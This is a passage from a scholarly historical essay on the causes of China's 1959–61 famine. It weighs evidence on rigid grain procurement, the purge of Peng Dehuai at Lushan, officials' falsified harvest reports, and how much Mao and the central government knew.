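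Meng and colleagues compared these numbers with the climate and soil of 511 counties. Within the same province, counties with better soil and warmer springs had lost more of their famine-era children, though spring rainfall showed no clear pattern. The method misses deaths among the old and can't distinguish infants who died from births that never happened. But the pattern appeared among counties under the same provincial leader, so differences between leaders don't fully explain the losses.

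Productive counties near cities and railways lost more children than equally productive counties farther away. This fits Fan and colleagues' observation that the centre set particularly high targets near railways and large rivers, where it could move grain easily.

### A worked example

Meng and colleagues use an imaginary country to show how a fixed quota can starve the most productive region. Regions A and B grow grain, and a city grows none. All three have the same population, and each needs 100 tons of food to survive. In four years out of five, A harvests 250 tons and B harvests 170. In the fifth year both lose a fifth of their crop, which leaves A with 200 tons and B with 136.

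Planners set quotas from the average harvest they expect:

Region A: 0.8 × 250 + 0.2 × 200 = 240 tons

Region B: 0.8 × 170 + 0.2 × 136 = 163 tons

Together they come to 403 tons, or 134 tons each for A, B and the city. To give each that amount, the planners take 106 tons from A and 29 from B every year, whatever the harvest.

In a normal year A keeps 144 tons of grain and B keeps 141, so nobody goes hungry. In a bad year A keeps only 94 and B keeps 107. Both lose the same percentage of their crop, but A loses 50 tons and B only 34. A starves even though it grew twice as much as it needed. The country has 336 tons and needs 300, and the city still receives 134.

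The first row below is Meng and colleagues' result for a bad year. The other two are calculated from the same numbers but do not appear in their paper.

| Quota rule in a bad year | A keeps | B keeps | City receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quotas, accurate figures | 94 | 107 | 134 |
| Quotas adjusted to the real harvest | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| Fixed quotas, figures inflated by 20 per cent | 73 | 101 | 161 |

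In the second row, planners wait for the harvest and divide the 336 tons equally. They take 88 tons from A and 24 from B, and everyone has enough.

In the third row, planners believe reports that are a fifth too high. They expect 288 tons from A and 196 from B, enough to give each population 161 tons, so they take 127 tons from A and 35 from B. In a normal year A would still keep 123 tons, so the exaggeration would do no visible harm until the harvest failed.

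An exaggeration of 20 per cent was modest for 1958, when half the provinces that Fan and colleagues studied at least doubled their figures. If A and B did the same and planners believed them, A would owe 211 tons in a bad year, more than its entire harvest.

### Estimating the share of deaths

To measure this effect in real provinces, Meng and colleagues needed to know what harvest the planners had expected. They assumed that planners took the last verified harvest, from two years earlier, and added two years of growth at the recent average rate:

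expected harvest = harvest two years earlier × (1 + average growth rate)²

production gap = expected harvest − actual harvest

Suppose a province grew 300 kilograms of grain per person in 1957 and its output had been rising by 3 per cent a year. Planners would expect about 318 kilograms in 1959. If peasants harvested only 260, the production gap would be 58 kilograms per person.

Between 1954 and 1964, provincial death rates were close to normal when the gap was below 30 kilograms and generally higher when it was larger, though they did not rise steadily with the gap. Meng and colleagues used this relationship to predict how many extra deaths the gaps of the famine years should have caused, then divided that number by the recorded extra deaths. They found that inflexible procurement accounted for 32 to 43 per cent of famine deaths, depending on whether they allowed for radical policies and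 for nationwide changes from year to year. In their appendix, they used the officially reported harvests instead of the reconstructed ones and got a range of 29 to 40 per cent.

The uneven spread of the gaps across provinces was crucial. The average gap in the famine years was only about 15 kilograms per person, and if every province had had that gap, the model would predict almost no extra deaths.

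These percentages are rough, and Meng and colleagues call them illustrative. Their method can't separate the harm of taking too much grain from the harm of sending relief too late. The sample also omits Sichuan, which had no usable death figures for 1958 and 1959. They say the sample covers 87 per cent of famine deaths, which is impossible if the total includes Sichuan's 7.5 million registered excess deaths. They also give the predicted death rate without any gap as 10.26 per thousand, but the calculation they print (13.6 − 8.23 × 0.165) gives 12.2.

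### Promotion, labour and the cities

*The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) examined another cause, the ambitions of provincial leaders. Some leaders were full members of the party's Central Committee, while others were alternates, a lower rank with far fewer privileges. Alternates had a realistic chance of promotion, whereas full members could hope only for the Politburo, which very few ever entered. Kung and Chen found that provinces under alternates had an excess procurement ratio about 3 per cent higher than provinces under full members, and about 1.1 more deaths per thousand people. They concluded that political rank explained 16.83 per cent of the excess death rate.

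That figure is no longer safe to use. In 2023, the American Political Science Review's editors published a warning under the article's own title, *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*. They state that the article may contain errors in its models and data that make its core findings unreliable, and that the original data are unavailable.

Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, tested the idea again by comparing leaders ranked just above and just below the line between the two grades, who should otherwise have been similar. The difference in procurement near the line was three times the average difference between the two groups. This supports the claim that ambition led officials to take more grain, as do the promotions of men like Li Jingquan, but it doesn't resolve the problems with the estimate of 16.83 per cent.

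Li and Yang's *The Great Leap Forward* attributes 61 per cent of the fall in farm output to excessive procurement and the diversion of workers and other resources from agriculture. An earlier version of the work, An, Li and Yang's *China's Great Leap* (2001), explains how these causes reduced successive harvests. In 1958 the government recruited 16.4 million rural workers to the cities, and the loss of labour reduced the next harvest. The state then took too much of what remained. Hungry peasants had less strength to plant and tend the following crop, so the harvest fell again.

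In this sequence, procurement was a cause of the poor harvests as well as a consequence of the plan. The size of its effect is less certain. In the 2001 version, procurement accounted for 51.7 per cent of the fall, diverted resources for 28.6 per cent, and bad weather, which the government blamed, for 16.2 per cent. Procurement and diverted resources together accounted for 80 per cent, compared with 61 per cent in the published article.

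Meng and colleagues' reconstruction of the harvests is also hard to reconcile with Li and Yang's results, and neither group resolves the conflict. The reconstruction uses only natural conditions, land and rural population, yet its national totals for 1958–60 are close to the official ones. If those factors alone could reproduce the collapse, diverted labour and hunger must have mattered less than Li and Yang found.

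A third line of research concerns the priority the state gave to cities, where residents had a guaranteed ration that villagers lacked. Justin Yifu Lin and Dennis Tao Yang, in "Food Availability, Entitlements and the Chinese Famine of 1959–61" (2000), found that death rates were higher in provinces where more of the population was rural and in those where the harvest fell below its usual level. By contrast, when Meng and colleagues added the size of the urban population to their own analysis, they estimated more deaths in provinces with more townspeople, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from chance.

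Adding these percentages together would not show how much of the famine remains unexplained, because Li and Yang's 61 per cent is a share of the lost grain and Meng and colleagues' 32 to 43 per cent is a share of the deaths. The causes also overlap. Diverted labour widened the production gap by reducing the harvest, and ambitious provincial leaders did harm largely by collecting more grain.

Even perfect measurements of each cause's share of the same outcome would not add up to 100 per cent, because several of these causes had to occur together. In the worked example, region A falls 6 tons short in a bad year. A normal harvest, flexible quotas, or 6 of the city's 34 spare tons would each have prevented the shortage. Each of the three causes therefore explains 100 per cent of the hunger, for a total of 300 per cent. Meng and colleagues overlook this when they suggest that deaths could have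 been 57 to 68 per cent lower without the other factors.

### The dispute over rigidity

Fan and colleagues accept that procurement was rigid during the famine but deny that it always was. For each year from 1954 to 1962, they compared the change in each province's harvest with the change in its procurement. In every year except 1959 and 1960, provinces with worse harvests generally delivered less grain. In 1959, provinces with larger losses tended to deliver slightly more, though this could be chance, and in 1960 there was no relationship.

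The procurement system adjusted after the floods of 1954. Hubei's procurement fell from 1.95 million tons in 1953 to 1.5 million in 1954. The province normally sent grain to the rest of the country, but that year it received 0.45 million tons. Provinces that had escaped the floods delivered about 3.5 million tons more to help. After another flood in 1956, the centre cut Hebei's procurement from 1.65 to 1.25 million tons. Fan and colleagues conclude that the centre could adjust quotas when it knew about a bad harvest, and that false reports kept it from knowing in 1959 and 1960.

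Some of the adjustment may have been involuntary, since collectors can't take grain that doesn't exist. Meng and colleagues also cite evidence that relief in 1954 did not match each region's losses. But the shipments into Hubei must have been deliberate, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the system could not respond within a year.

Meng and colleagues' own figures suggest something in between. If quotas had ignored the harvest completely, each kilogram missing from the expected harvest would have left villagers with a kilogram less. The estimated loss was about half a kilogram in ordinary years and 0.7 kilograms in 1958–60. The state therefore absorbed about half of a shortfall in normal times. It may have absorbed less during the Leap, but the difference is within the margin of error and reverses with the officially reported harvests.

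Floods were also much easier to report than the losses of 1959. Nobody could blame a county secretary for a Yangtze flood, whereas a poor harvest in 1959 looked like a failure of the Leap or of the official reporting it. This makes Fan and colleagues' explanation for the difference between 1954 and 1959 persuasive. But their comparison can't show that the centre was ignorant of the losses, because procurement would have looked the same if the leaders had known and taken the grain anyway.

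False reports also weaken the case for flexible quotas. In the worked example, suppose planners wait for the bad harvest before setting quotas, but both regions report a fifth more grain than they gathered. A then reports 240 tons and B reports 163, as the planners had expected before the harvest. The quotas remain 106 and 29 tons, and A is again left with 94. A flexible system with these false reports therefore does as much harm as a rigid system with accurate forecasts.

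After the famine the government kept the quota system but took less grain. Procurement fell to about 10 per cent of output by 1965 and stayed between 6 and 19 per cent for the next twenty years. Output per person dropped by 5 to 10 per cent several times in that period, and no famine followed.

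## The purge of Peng Dehuai and its effect on criticism

In July 1959 China's leaders met at Lushan, a mountain resort in Jiangxi province, to correct the mistakes of the Leap. Collectors had not yet taken the autumn grain, and most of the people who would die in the famine were still alive. By the middle of August the leaders had instead purged the defence minister, Marshal Peng Dehuai, for criticising the campaign, and had begun to hunt for others who shared his doubts. (He is a different person from the demographer Peng, whose death estimates appear above.)

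### Moderation before the conference

Mao had been restraining the Leap since late 1958. *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (Bernstein, 2006) describes how he condemned officials for working peasants to exhaustion without enough food or rest, and recognised that fear of being labelled "rightist" had driven them to it. He demanded remedies but would not give up the campaign.

Leadership meetings at Zhengzhou, Wuchang and Shanghai between November 1958 and April 1959 dealt largely with what the party called the "communist wind", in which commune officials took pigs, vegetables and labour from the villages without payment, as if private and village property no longer existed. In March and April 1959 the central leadership made them return property and settle their accounts. By July about half of the communal kitchens had closed, and Mao was willing to let more close. He even compared China's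 treatment of its peasants with that of Stalin, who had "drained the pond to catch the fish". But he was thinking mainly of the communes' seizures, and state procurement continued.

Peng had commanded China's forces in Korea and sat on the Politburo. In *Memoirs of a Chinese Marshal*, Peng (1984) recalls doubting the harvest figures at Wuchang, where colleagues were talking of 450 or 500 million tons of grain. He warned that it would be easier to raise a published figure later than to lower it. Mao proposed publishing 375 million, the minimum that Tan Zhenlin had guaranteed. In December Peng toured his home province of Hunan, where he found a county exhibition that had swapped the output figures for 1957 and 1958 to show an increase. He then telegraphed the centre, advising it to buy 45 million tons of grain that year instead of 60 million.

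Peng spent the late spring of 1959 in Eastern Europe. When he returned in June, his deputy, Huang Kecheng, told him that Gansu, supposedly a surplus province in April, was now seriously short of grain, and that the army had few vehicles to spare for relief. Peng was tired and asked Huang to go to Lushan in his place, but Huang preferred to stay in Beijing.

### Peng's letter

The conference opened on 2 July in a cheerful mood. Peng spoke seven times in his discussion group during the first eight days. Zhou Xiaozhou, the first secretary of Hunan, privately explained to him how the false figures had arisen. Higher officials had kept sending reports back as "not final" until the cadres below understood that their superiors wanted bigger numbers. Zhou urged Peng to talk to Mao.

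On the morning of 13 July Peng went to see Mao, but the guards told him that Mao had just gone to bed. Peng wrote a letter that evening instead and sent it the next day, intending it for Mao alone.

Peng began with the Leap's "indisputable" achievements and wrote that grain and cotton output had certainly risen by 30 per cent in 1958. Grain output had really risen by about 3 per cent, so the most famous critic of false harvest figures was repeating one himself. He then complained that the government had started too many construction projects, and asked it to suspend those it could not finish. He wrote that the backyard furnaces had wasted materials and labour, and had cost over 2 billion yuan in subsidies. Exaggerated reports, he added, had convinced everyone that the food problem was solved and had long kept the leaders from learning the real situation.

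Peng put much of this down to "petty-bourgeois fanaticism", a Marxist term of abuse for reckless enthusiasm, and counted himself among those it had misled. He advised against looking for people to blame. He ended by predicting that China could basically catch up with Britain in four years instead of fifteen.

Peng mentioned hunger once, writing in brackets that "some of our people still do not have enough food". He cited this and the small cloth ration as examples of the poverty that had made people eager for the Leap. He wrote nothing about famine or deaths, and he did not ask Mao to reduce procurement, stop exports or send relief.

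Accounts of Lushan often make Peng sound more explicit than he was in his letter. Li (1999), in *No Dissent*, writes that Mao did not want to hear the "warnings of looming famine" from Peng and his supporters. Li Rui was there as Mao's secretary and may have been remembering what they said aloud, but his description does not fit the letter. Censors probably did not remove a warning from it, because the published text dates from after the party had cleared Peng's name, when a prophecy of famine would only have helped his reputation.

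Peng may have been cautious, but he probably also underestimated the danger. He knew about the shortages in Gansu and Shandong, yet three years later he still described 1958 as an exceptional harvest that officials had gathered badly and wasted.

### Mao's reply

Mao had the party's General Office print the letter for everyone at the conference on 16 July, under the heading "Comrade Peng Dehuai's Statement of Opinions". Two days later Peng asked for the copies back, saying he had written it in haste. Around 20 July Zhou Xiaozhou and Zhang Wentian, a deputy foreign minister, told the conference that they broadly agreed with Peng.

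Mao (1959) answered on 23 July in his *Speech At The Lushan Conference*, and was in some ways harder on the Leap than Peng had been. Peng had found gains as well as losses in the steel drive, whereas Mao called it "a great catastrophe" and accepted the main responsibility for sending 90 million people into it. He conceded that the Leap had partly failed, but described the shortages as a temporary lack of vegetables, hair-grips and soap.

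Mao then turned to the critics, who he said were wavering and stood only "thirty kilometres" from the rightists. He found it revealing that they mentioned losses before gains. Peng later said that he had put the gains first in his letter and that a copyist had reversed the order. If so, Mao took a clerical error as a sign of disloyalty. Peng had an obvious motive for giving this explanation, but Mao's remark shows that even the order in which a critic listed gains and losses had become dangerous.

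In the best-known passage, Mao imagined newspapers printing a mistake from each of the country's 700,000 production brigades, and said that the state would collapse within a week. He threatened that if nine-tenths of what the government did was bad and the press published it all, he would lead the peasants to overthrow the government, and would raise another army if the existing one refused to follow him. He admitted that he was exaggerating, and nobody at Lushan had proposed such a press. Still, he was speaking about the army's loyalty in front of Peng, the defence minister, and his listeners could hardly have missed that he was asking them to choose between the two men.

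In the same speech, Mao told officials to speak up without fear of expulsion or even execution, and said that people could contradict the chairman. But he also said that when people attacked him, he listened for a week or two and then counter-attacked, which his audience had good reason to take seriously.

Peng recalled that Mao had also called the letter an organised, anti-party programme that day, but the surviving text of the speech contains no such charge. Either the text is incomplete or Peng, writing years later, confused the speech with the accusations that followed.

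### The leaders choose a side

From then on the conference was about loyalty to Mao. Zhou Enlai had earlier been cautious, but Mao had pointedly praised him for now standing firm, and Zhou attacked Peng. According to Li, nobody had the courage to defend the accused. Huang Kecheng, who had by then arrived at Lushan, reassured worried colleagues that "The Chairman will not err."

On 24 July two colleagues spent two hours urging Peng to consider the interests of the party, and all three were in tears when they parted. Peng decided to confess. He wrote afterwards that he had accepted almost everything others called an error, and had exaggerated some of it, because he believed a loss of prestige for Mao and the party leadership would have harmed communism everywhere. But he refused to confess to leading a secret "military club". When officers at a later meeting in Beijing shouted at him to confess,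 he told them to expel him from the party and shoot him.

The Central Committee met at Lushan from 2 to 16 August. On the first day Mao wrote a mocking letter, apparently to Zhang Wentian, saying that he had relapsed into his "old illness". At the end of the meeting the committee condemned an "anti-party clique" headed by Peng. Lin Biao replaced him as defence minister. Huang, Zhang and Zhou Xiaozhou also lost their posts, and Li, who would not denounce Peng, was sent to a labour camp. Peng died in 1974 after years of imprisonment and beatings.

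The accuracy of Peng's letter had little to do with the verdict against him. In January 1962 Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, admitted that many of the facts in it were correct and that a Politburo member was entitled to write to the chairman. He still defended the purge, arguing in a speech that Schoenhals and Stone (1990) translated in *More Edited Records* that Peng had led a faction with foreign connections. Liu said that others who had made the same criticisms had a right to do so. Schoenhals and Stone find little support for the charge that Peng led a faction, and they cite the historian Roderick MacFarquhar's judgement that he was almost certainly innocent of colluding with the Soviet Union.

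### The Anti-Right Deviation Struggle

The Central Committee's meeting also began the Anti-Right Deviation Struggle, a campaign against party members who doubted the Leap. According to an official count from 1962, the party punished more than three million of its roughly 14 million members. Those punished included cadres who reported harvests and collected grain, whereas the 1957 campaign had mainly punished critics outside the party.

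Peng's fall was frightening because he had taken so few risks. He had known Mao for thirty years and had written to him politely and in private, during a conference called to discuss mistakes. Democratic centralism allowed debate in principle, but Peng's case showed that the leader could later treat debate as opposition. A county secretary had far less protection than a marshal like Peng. Reporting that his villages were starving might bring them relief, but he alone would be punished for it.

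After the Lushan conference, Mao revived the Leap with a campaign that Bernstein describes as extremely harsh. According to Fan and colleagues, local officials continued to report high yields in 1959, although output had fallen sharply. Some began to report modest declines only in 1960, after a second large fall. Meanwhile, the central government moved still more rural workers into industry. Grain collectors went out in October and November 1959, two to three months after the purge, and the deadliest months followed.

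This sequence suggests that the purge made the famine worse, but comparisons between provinces have not shown by how much. The productive provinces that Meng and colleagues studied had more deaths in 1960, but they had purged fewer people in 1957. That counts against a simple link between local purges and deaths, though the 1957 purges came before Peng's. Even good provincial figures for 1959 could miss much of the effect, because cadres in provinces that punished few people also knew what had happened to Peng.

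### The dictator's dilemma

The more subordinates fear a ruler, the less he can trust what they tell him, a problem the economist Ronald Wintrobe named the "dictator's dilemma". Wintrobe was mostly concerned with loyalty, since a ruler surrounded by frightened people can't tell supporters from enemies. Other writers have applied the idea to information about policy. Mao faced both problems after Lushan, because officials who believed in the Leap and officials who were afraid to criticise it said the same things.

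Putkaradze (2024), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, turned the idea into a mathematical model. A ruler sets a target, such as a level of grain output, and tries to correct any departure from it. He can't observe output himself and depends on advisers, who hide part of every shortfall. The model has these elements:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value used |
|---|---|---|
| v | Real output minus the target; negative when output falls short | Varies |
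| e | The advisers' distortion; negative when they hide a shortfall | Varies |
| v − e | The gap that the ruler sees | Varies |
| α | How fast the ruler's orders take effect | 0.5 per month |
| k | How fast the distortion grows | 0.05 per month |
| σ | The size of random shocks, such as bad weather | Varies |

Two equations describe how the real gap and the distortion change over a short time dt:

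dv = α(e − v) dt + σ dW

de = −k g(e, v) dt

In the first equation, the ruler acts to close the gap he sees, while random shocks (dW) move output up or down. Suppose output is 30 million tons below target and the advisers conceal 25 million of that. The ruler sees a gap of 5 million tons and at first closes it by 2.5 million a month. With honest advice, he would at first close the real gap by 15 million a month.

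The second equation makes the distortion grow. The function g increases with the country's distance from its target and is never negative, so advisers never take back an exaggeration. Putkaradze's reason is that an adviser who suddenly told the truth would seem to be reporting a new disaster and would have to explain it.

In simulations that start with honest advisers, a new ruler does well for about a year, and the initial gap shrinks to roughly a tenth of its size. Then the hidden shortfall begins to grow, and within about twelve years the gap is several times larger than at the start. The ruler notices little, because v − e stays small. Making his orders take effect ten times as fast only halves the damage. Consulting several advisers doesn't help if they all distort their reports in the same direction.

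This result follows almost directly from the assumptions. The ruler believes he is steering output towards the target, but he is steering it towards e. Since e can only fall, output eventually falls too. When Putkaradze lets advisers withdraw small exaggerations, the country often remains stable, although several shocks close together can still push it into decline. In the model, the country's stability therefore depends heavily on whether subordinates can safely correct an earlier report.

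Putkaradze tests the model on Soviet grain harvests from 1928 to 1940, but the test is weak. The model needs two numbers for each year, the real shortfall and the part that advisers concealed. The data supply only one, the difference between official Soviet output and a lower Western estimate. This difference measures misreporting, but Putkaradze treats it as the shortfall, with official output as the ruler's target. He also fits the curve's shape and position to the same figures he then compares it with. The fitted curve begins almost fourteen years before 1924, when Stalin took power, which would place the start of the distortion under the tsar. Putkaradze warns against taking this date literally, but it does not support the model.

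China fits the model only in part. With the chosen value of k, an early distortion takes about fourteen months to double, whereas Chinese provinces doubled their reported harvests within a single season. Exaggerations also shrank before Lushan. The leaders had claimed at least 375 million tons for 1958, but Peng's figure of a 30 per cent increase implies about 250 million. If his figure reflected the planners' view, they had already dropped more than two-thirds of the exaggeration. In the model's terms, officials could still take back a false report in early 1959, and the purge made this far more dangerous. Because k is constant, the equations cannot represent a ruler abruptly changing how afraid his subordinates are.

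### Would fewer people have died if Mao had listened?

By Fan and colleagues' figures, about 70 per cent of the famine's victims died in 1960 and 1961, and others died in the last months of 1959. A change of policy in August 1959 could therefore, in principle, have saved most of the victims. Relief worked quickly when it came. After the centre began nationwide relief in early 1961, deaths fell from over ten million in 1960 to about two million, although villages kept less grain per person than before.

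It was too late to save the 1959 harvest, but the centre could still cut procurement quotas, as it had done quickly after the floods of 1954 and 1956. If it had taken 15 million tons less grain in the autumn of 1959, the size of the cut Peng had proposed in his telegram, and the grain had been spread evenly, each villager would have had about 28 kilograms more, or some 275 calories a day.

Exports could have supplied part of that. Net grain exports were 4.16 million tons in 1959, the highest of the 1950s and 1960s, and another 2.66 million in 1960. The 1960 exports alone would have given 13 million people 200 kilograms each, close to what the average villager ate that year. But some of the 1959 exports had already been shipped by August, and the rest of a 15-million-ton cut would have had to come from reserves, town rations or grain that officials were going to sell back anyway.

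The size of the state's grain reserves is unclear. The journalist Jasper Becker, quoted in the London Review of Books essay *‘Plant less, produce more, harvest less’*, wrote that urban granaries were full and that other countries were ready to send grain. Peng, however, thought the reserves had shrunk after the 1958 harvest.

The main problem with the counterfactual is that Peng's letter asked for none of these measures. If Mao had accepted all of it, the government would have stopped some construction projects and reviewed its mistakes, but the communes and the Leap would have continued. The case is stronger if it includes Peng's other advice. He had asked for lower procurement in his telegram, and he later wrote that he had opposed putting exports ahead of the home market.

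The earlier moderation is also weak evidence of what a gentler Leap would have achieved. As Bernstein shows, Mao wanted to curb abuses without abandoning the campaign, and deaths were rising in 1959 before Peng's purge. Even if Mao had received Peng's letter more kindly, harvest reports would not have become honest by October, and the centre might still have overestimated the crop and taken too much.

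The letter may even have done harm by provoking Mao, who chose to treat a private letter as an attack. Liu complained in 1962 that Peng had written it when the leaders were already discussing how to correct their mistakes. Liu was defending the purge, but he was right about the timing, and the moderation might have lasted longer if Peng had not written it.

If Mao had merely ignored the letter and continued the moderation, fewer people would probably have died, because cadres would have had less reason to hide the bad harvest and strip the villages of grain. Saving most of the people who died in 1960 would have required much more, including lower quotas, an end to exports and relief for the worst-hit counties that winter. The government had the means to take at least some of these measures, but neither Mao in his speech at Lushan nor Peng in his letter proposed them.

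## Whether Mao and the central government knew about the famine

Mao had read reports of starvation in the countryside before he purged Peng Dehuai in August 1959. Historians disagree about how much he and the other leaders knew over the next fourteen months, when most of the victims died. How much they knew determines how much honest reports could have achieved.

Fan and colleagues argue that the central government was largely unaware of the famine until late 1960. Several historians who have worked in party archives argue that the government knew and continued with the Leap. Others think the leaders had plenty of warnings but played them down and blamed somebody else.

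### Inferring knowledge from grain

No available document records what Mao believed in the winter of 1959, so Fan and colleagues looked at what each level of government did with grain. The centre decided how much grain each province had to send out or would receive. From 1958, provincial governments decided the rest and could return some procured grain to hungry villages as sell-back grain. Before that, they had needed Beijing's permission to return more than planned. Local officials also ran the granaries, and Li Xiannian, the vice-premier in charge of economic planning, later said that they often used stored grain without telling the centre.

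The test assumes that officials who know a province is starving will leave more grain there. Changes in transfers between provinces should therefore show what Beijing knew, and changes in sell-back grain should show what provincial officials knew. Fan and colleagues used data for 1954 to 1966 and four measures of how badly each province suffered: the fall in its grain output, its official excess death rate, the number of people born in each year who were counted in the 1990 census, and deaths of children aged one to six recorded in the 1988 survey of women. Statisticians compiled these figures long after the famine, so Beijing did not have them at the time.

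The table shows how much each kind of grain movement changed for every 100 tons by which a province's harvest fell below its 1955–57 average. An asterisk marks results too close to zero to distinguish from chance.

| Year | Grain sent out of the province (tons) | Grain sold back to villages (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | −28 | +22 |
| 1956 | −29 | +26 |
| 1958 | −3* | +13 |
| 1959 | +4* | +15 |
| 1960 | −4* | +11 |
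| 1961 | −12 | +5 |
| 1962 | −18 | 0* |

After the floods of 1954 and 1956, the central government took much less grain from provinces with poor harvests. It made no clear allowance for poor harvests in 1959 and 1960, and began to do so again only in 1961. Provincial officials, however, returned more grain to the villages throughout the famine. Their granary stocks in 1959 were about 14 tons lower for every 100 tons of lost harvest. This nearly matches the 15 tons they sold back, which suggests that the grain came from those stocks.

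The other measures give mostly the same result, and by official death rates the centre even took more grain in 1959 from the provinces where more people were dying. But the link between official death rates and sell-back grain is weak in 1959, and it disappears when Fan and colleagues allow for each province's share of party members, which they use as a sign of radicalism. The link is firmer in 1960. The evidence that provincial officials knew by 1959 therefore comes mainly from the other three measures. The clearest of these, the fall in output, shows that officials knew grain was short, but not necessarily that they knew how many people were dying.

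They also did very little about it. By the estimate for 1960, a province with the highest official excess death rate, 57 per thousand, sold back only about 80,000 tons more grain than a province with no excess deaths. For a province of 30 million people, that is less than 3 kilograms each, or four to five days' food at what villagers were then eating. The real response may have been larger, since grain that saved lives also lowered the death rates used in the estimate. Fan and colleagues suggest that officials sold back so little because they could be punished if the centre discovered the missing stocks.

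The test is much better at showing what the provinces knew than what the central government knew. Officials who sent extra grain to hungry villages must have known the villages were hungry. A government that sent none may have been unaware of the hunger, unable to help, or unwilling to help. Fan and colleagues can rule out inability fairly convincingly, because central relief worked quickly in 1961.

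To rule out unwillingness, they argue that Mao could not have accepted the deaths of millions. Peasants were the party's base, he knew that famines had helped to bring down dynasties, and the famine weakened his position in the party. He also eventually reversed most of the Leap's policies. These are good reasons to think Mao did not want a famine, but he might still have refused to admit it was happening. Sending relief in the autumn of 1959 would have meant conceding that the Leap was failing, just after he had purged Peng for criticising it. His reversal shows that he would not tolerate the deaths indefinitely, but he could have known about them for some time before he acted.

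### Exports, stocks and sown land

Fan and colleagues conclude that the leaders exported so much grain in 1959 because they did not know the harvest had failed. Net exports reached a record that year, equal to more than 40 per cent of the grain that the centre moved between provinces. China imported only 2,000 tons of grain in 1959 and 66,000 tons in 1960, then 5.8 million tons in 1961. They find no commercial reason for the surge in exports. World grain prices had not risen much, China had no serious trade deficit, and its foreign reserves were steady at around 100 million dollars. The party later blamed the famine on repaying debts to the Soviet Union, but the pressure to repay came only after 1961.

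Dikötter, in *Key Arguments*, explains the exports without assuming that the leaders were unaware of the famine. In his account, China bought heavily from abroad in 1958, and when payment came due, Zhou Enlai, with Mao's backing, pressed the countryside to pay. The trade figures fit this account equally well. Fan and colleagues themselves note that the rise in exports roughly matched a rise in imports of other goods, so China had no trade deficit. The exports show that the government put its foreign purchases ahead of the villages' food. It could have done this because it believed there was a food surplus or because it cared more about the machinery.

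The state's grain stocks are strong evidence that Beijing could have sent relief in 1960, but they are no evidence that it knew relief was needed. State granaries held 16.5 million tons that year, enough to feed about 75 million people for a year at the average amount villagers kept in 1960. The state could not have given all of it away, because the same granaries supplied the towns, whose 131 million residents would have eaten it in about seven months. Local officials were also hiding withdrawals, so the central government may have thought it had even more grain.

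The smaller area sown with grain in 1959 is good evidence that Mao believed the 1958 harvest had been huge, although Fan and colleagues also attribute the cut to farm workers leaving for the cities. It isn't evidence of what he believed a year later, when deaths were approaching their peak, because peasants had sown most of the 1959 crop before the leaders met at Lushan.

### The reports that reached Mao

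From 2006, the historian Zhou Xun spent about five years collecting documents on the famine from provincial and local party archives, and she later published 121 of them. Her article about this work, *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence* (2016), argues that the leaders in Beijing knew the extent of the starvation and carried on because they thought deaths were necessary to reach their goal.

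News of hunger reached Beijing early. On 25 April 1958, the General Office of the party's Central Committee circulated a summary of telephone reports of food shortages in 16 provinces and regions. According to the summary, 1.3 million people in Anhui and 670,000 in Shandong had no food supplies, and 150,000 people in Shandong had fled their villages. Zhou Xun writes that almost a million people in Guangdong "suffered starvation". The political scientist Bernstein (2013), in *Zhou Xun (ed), The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*, quotes the document more fully, and the full passage reports that almost a million people there were short of food and seven had died. Bernstein thinks the reported shortages went well beyond those usual in spring, before the new crop ripened.

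A much graver report came from Yunnan later that year. In January 1958 the provincial government had put 90 per cent of the population to work on irrigation projects, for more than ten hours a day and with little food. By February workers at a reservoir in Luliang county had oedema, swelling caused by severe malnutrition, and many were dying. Officials denounced the cadre who reported it. By mid-August Luliang and the counties around it had recorded 169,000 cases of oedema and nearly 24,000 deaths. The provincial party committee finally sent its report to the centre in the autumn, with a note of self-criticism that blamed local cadres.

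Mao called it a good report. He replied that the provincial government had recognised its mistake, dealt with it correctly and would not repeat it, so a disaster had become a blessing. According to Zhou Xun, the central government then ordered that everyone in the country should eat at least 2,500 calories a day. Villagers did not have enough food to do this. Xie Fuzhi, the provincial leader responsible for the irrigation projects, soon became minister of public security.

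Bernstein judges Mao less harshly. He writes that Mao was really concerned when he learned in October 1958 that 40,000 people had starved in Yunnan, and that in the spring of 1959 he worried about 25.2 million people at risk of starvation. On either reading, Mao knew well before Lushan that people were starving, so he could have been ignorant only of the scale of the later famine.

The archives contain much less about what Mao learned after Lushan. Only seven of the 121 documents in Zhou Xun's book came directly from the central authorities, and about two-thirds date from 1961 and 1962, after Mao had ordered officials to find out what had happened. Dikötter's material has the same weakness. Roderick MacFarquhar points out in ChinaFile's *The Worst Man-Made Catastrophe, Ever* that many of Dikötter's best sources are reports by investigation teams that Beijing sent out belatedly. These reports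 are invaluable evidence of what happened in the villages in 1960, but the leaders could not have read them that year.

Many of the documents also show that local officials worked hard to keep Beijing uninformed. In one Guizhou county, the party secretary had the police confiscate about a hundred letters of complaint. In one of them, a cadre in the propaganda department told Mao about mass starvation and false output figures. The cadre was sent to do hard labour for writing it. A villager in Sichuan who begged the authorities to "save our lives" was savagely beaten. In Taihe county, Anhui, more than 85,000 people died in 1960, but officials reported 68,000 deaths. One district there reported only a third of its deaths.

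Some letters did reach the Central Committee. In the first half of February 1959, the Shandong party committee received 266 letters about food crises, some directly from their writers and others forwarded by the Central Committee. Forwarding the letters left the complaints with the provincial officials who had the most reason to hide the problem.

Bernstein's *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960: A Study in Wilfulness* argues that Mao should have known from what he learned in late 1958 that reviving the Leap after Lushan would harm the peasants at least as much again. This argument does not depend on finding a report from the winter of 1959. In the spring of 1960, Mao again expressed concern about abnormal deaths but did not apply the pressure needed to stop them.

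This is the best-supported version of the argument that Mao knew, because it requires only that he remembered what he had read and said a year earlier. It is also a more limited charge, since someone who ignores an obvious danger may not know of the deaths it causes. In his 2013 review, Bernstein writes that Mao essentially forgot about starvation from late summer 1959 until October 1960. That is hard to reconcile with Bernstein's earlier article, which describes Mao's concern in the spring of 1960. If the article is right, Mao knew of some of the deaths about six months before the policy changed.

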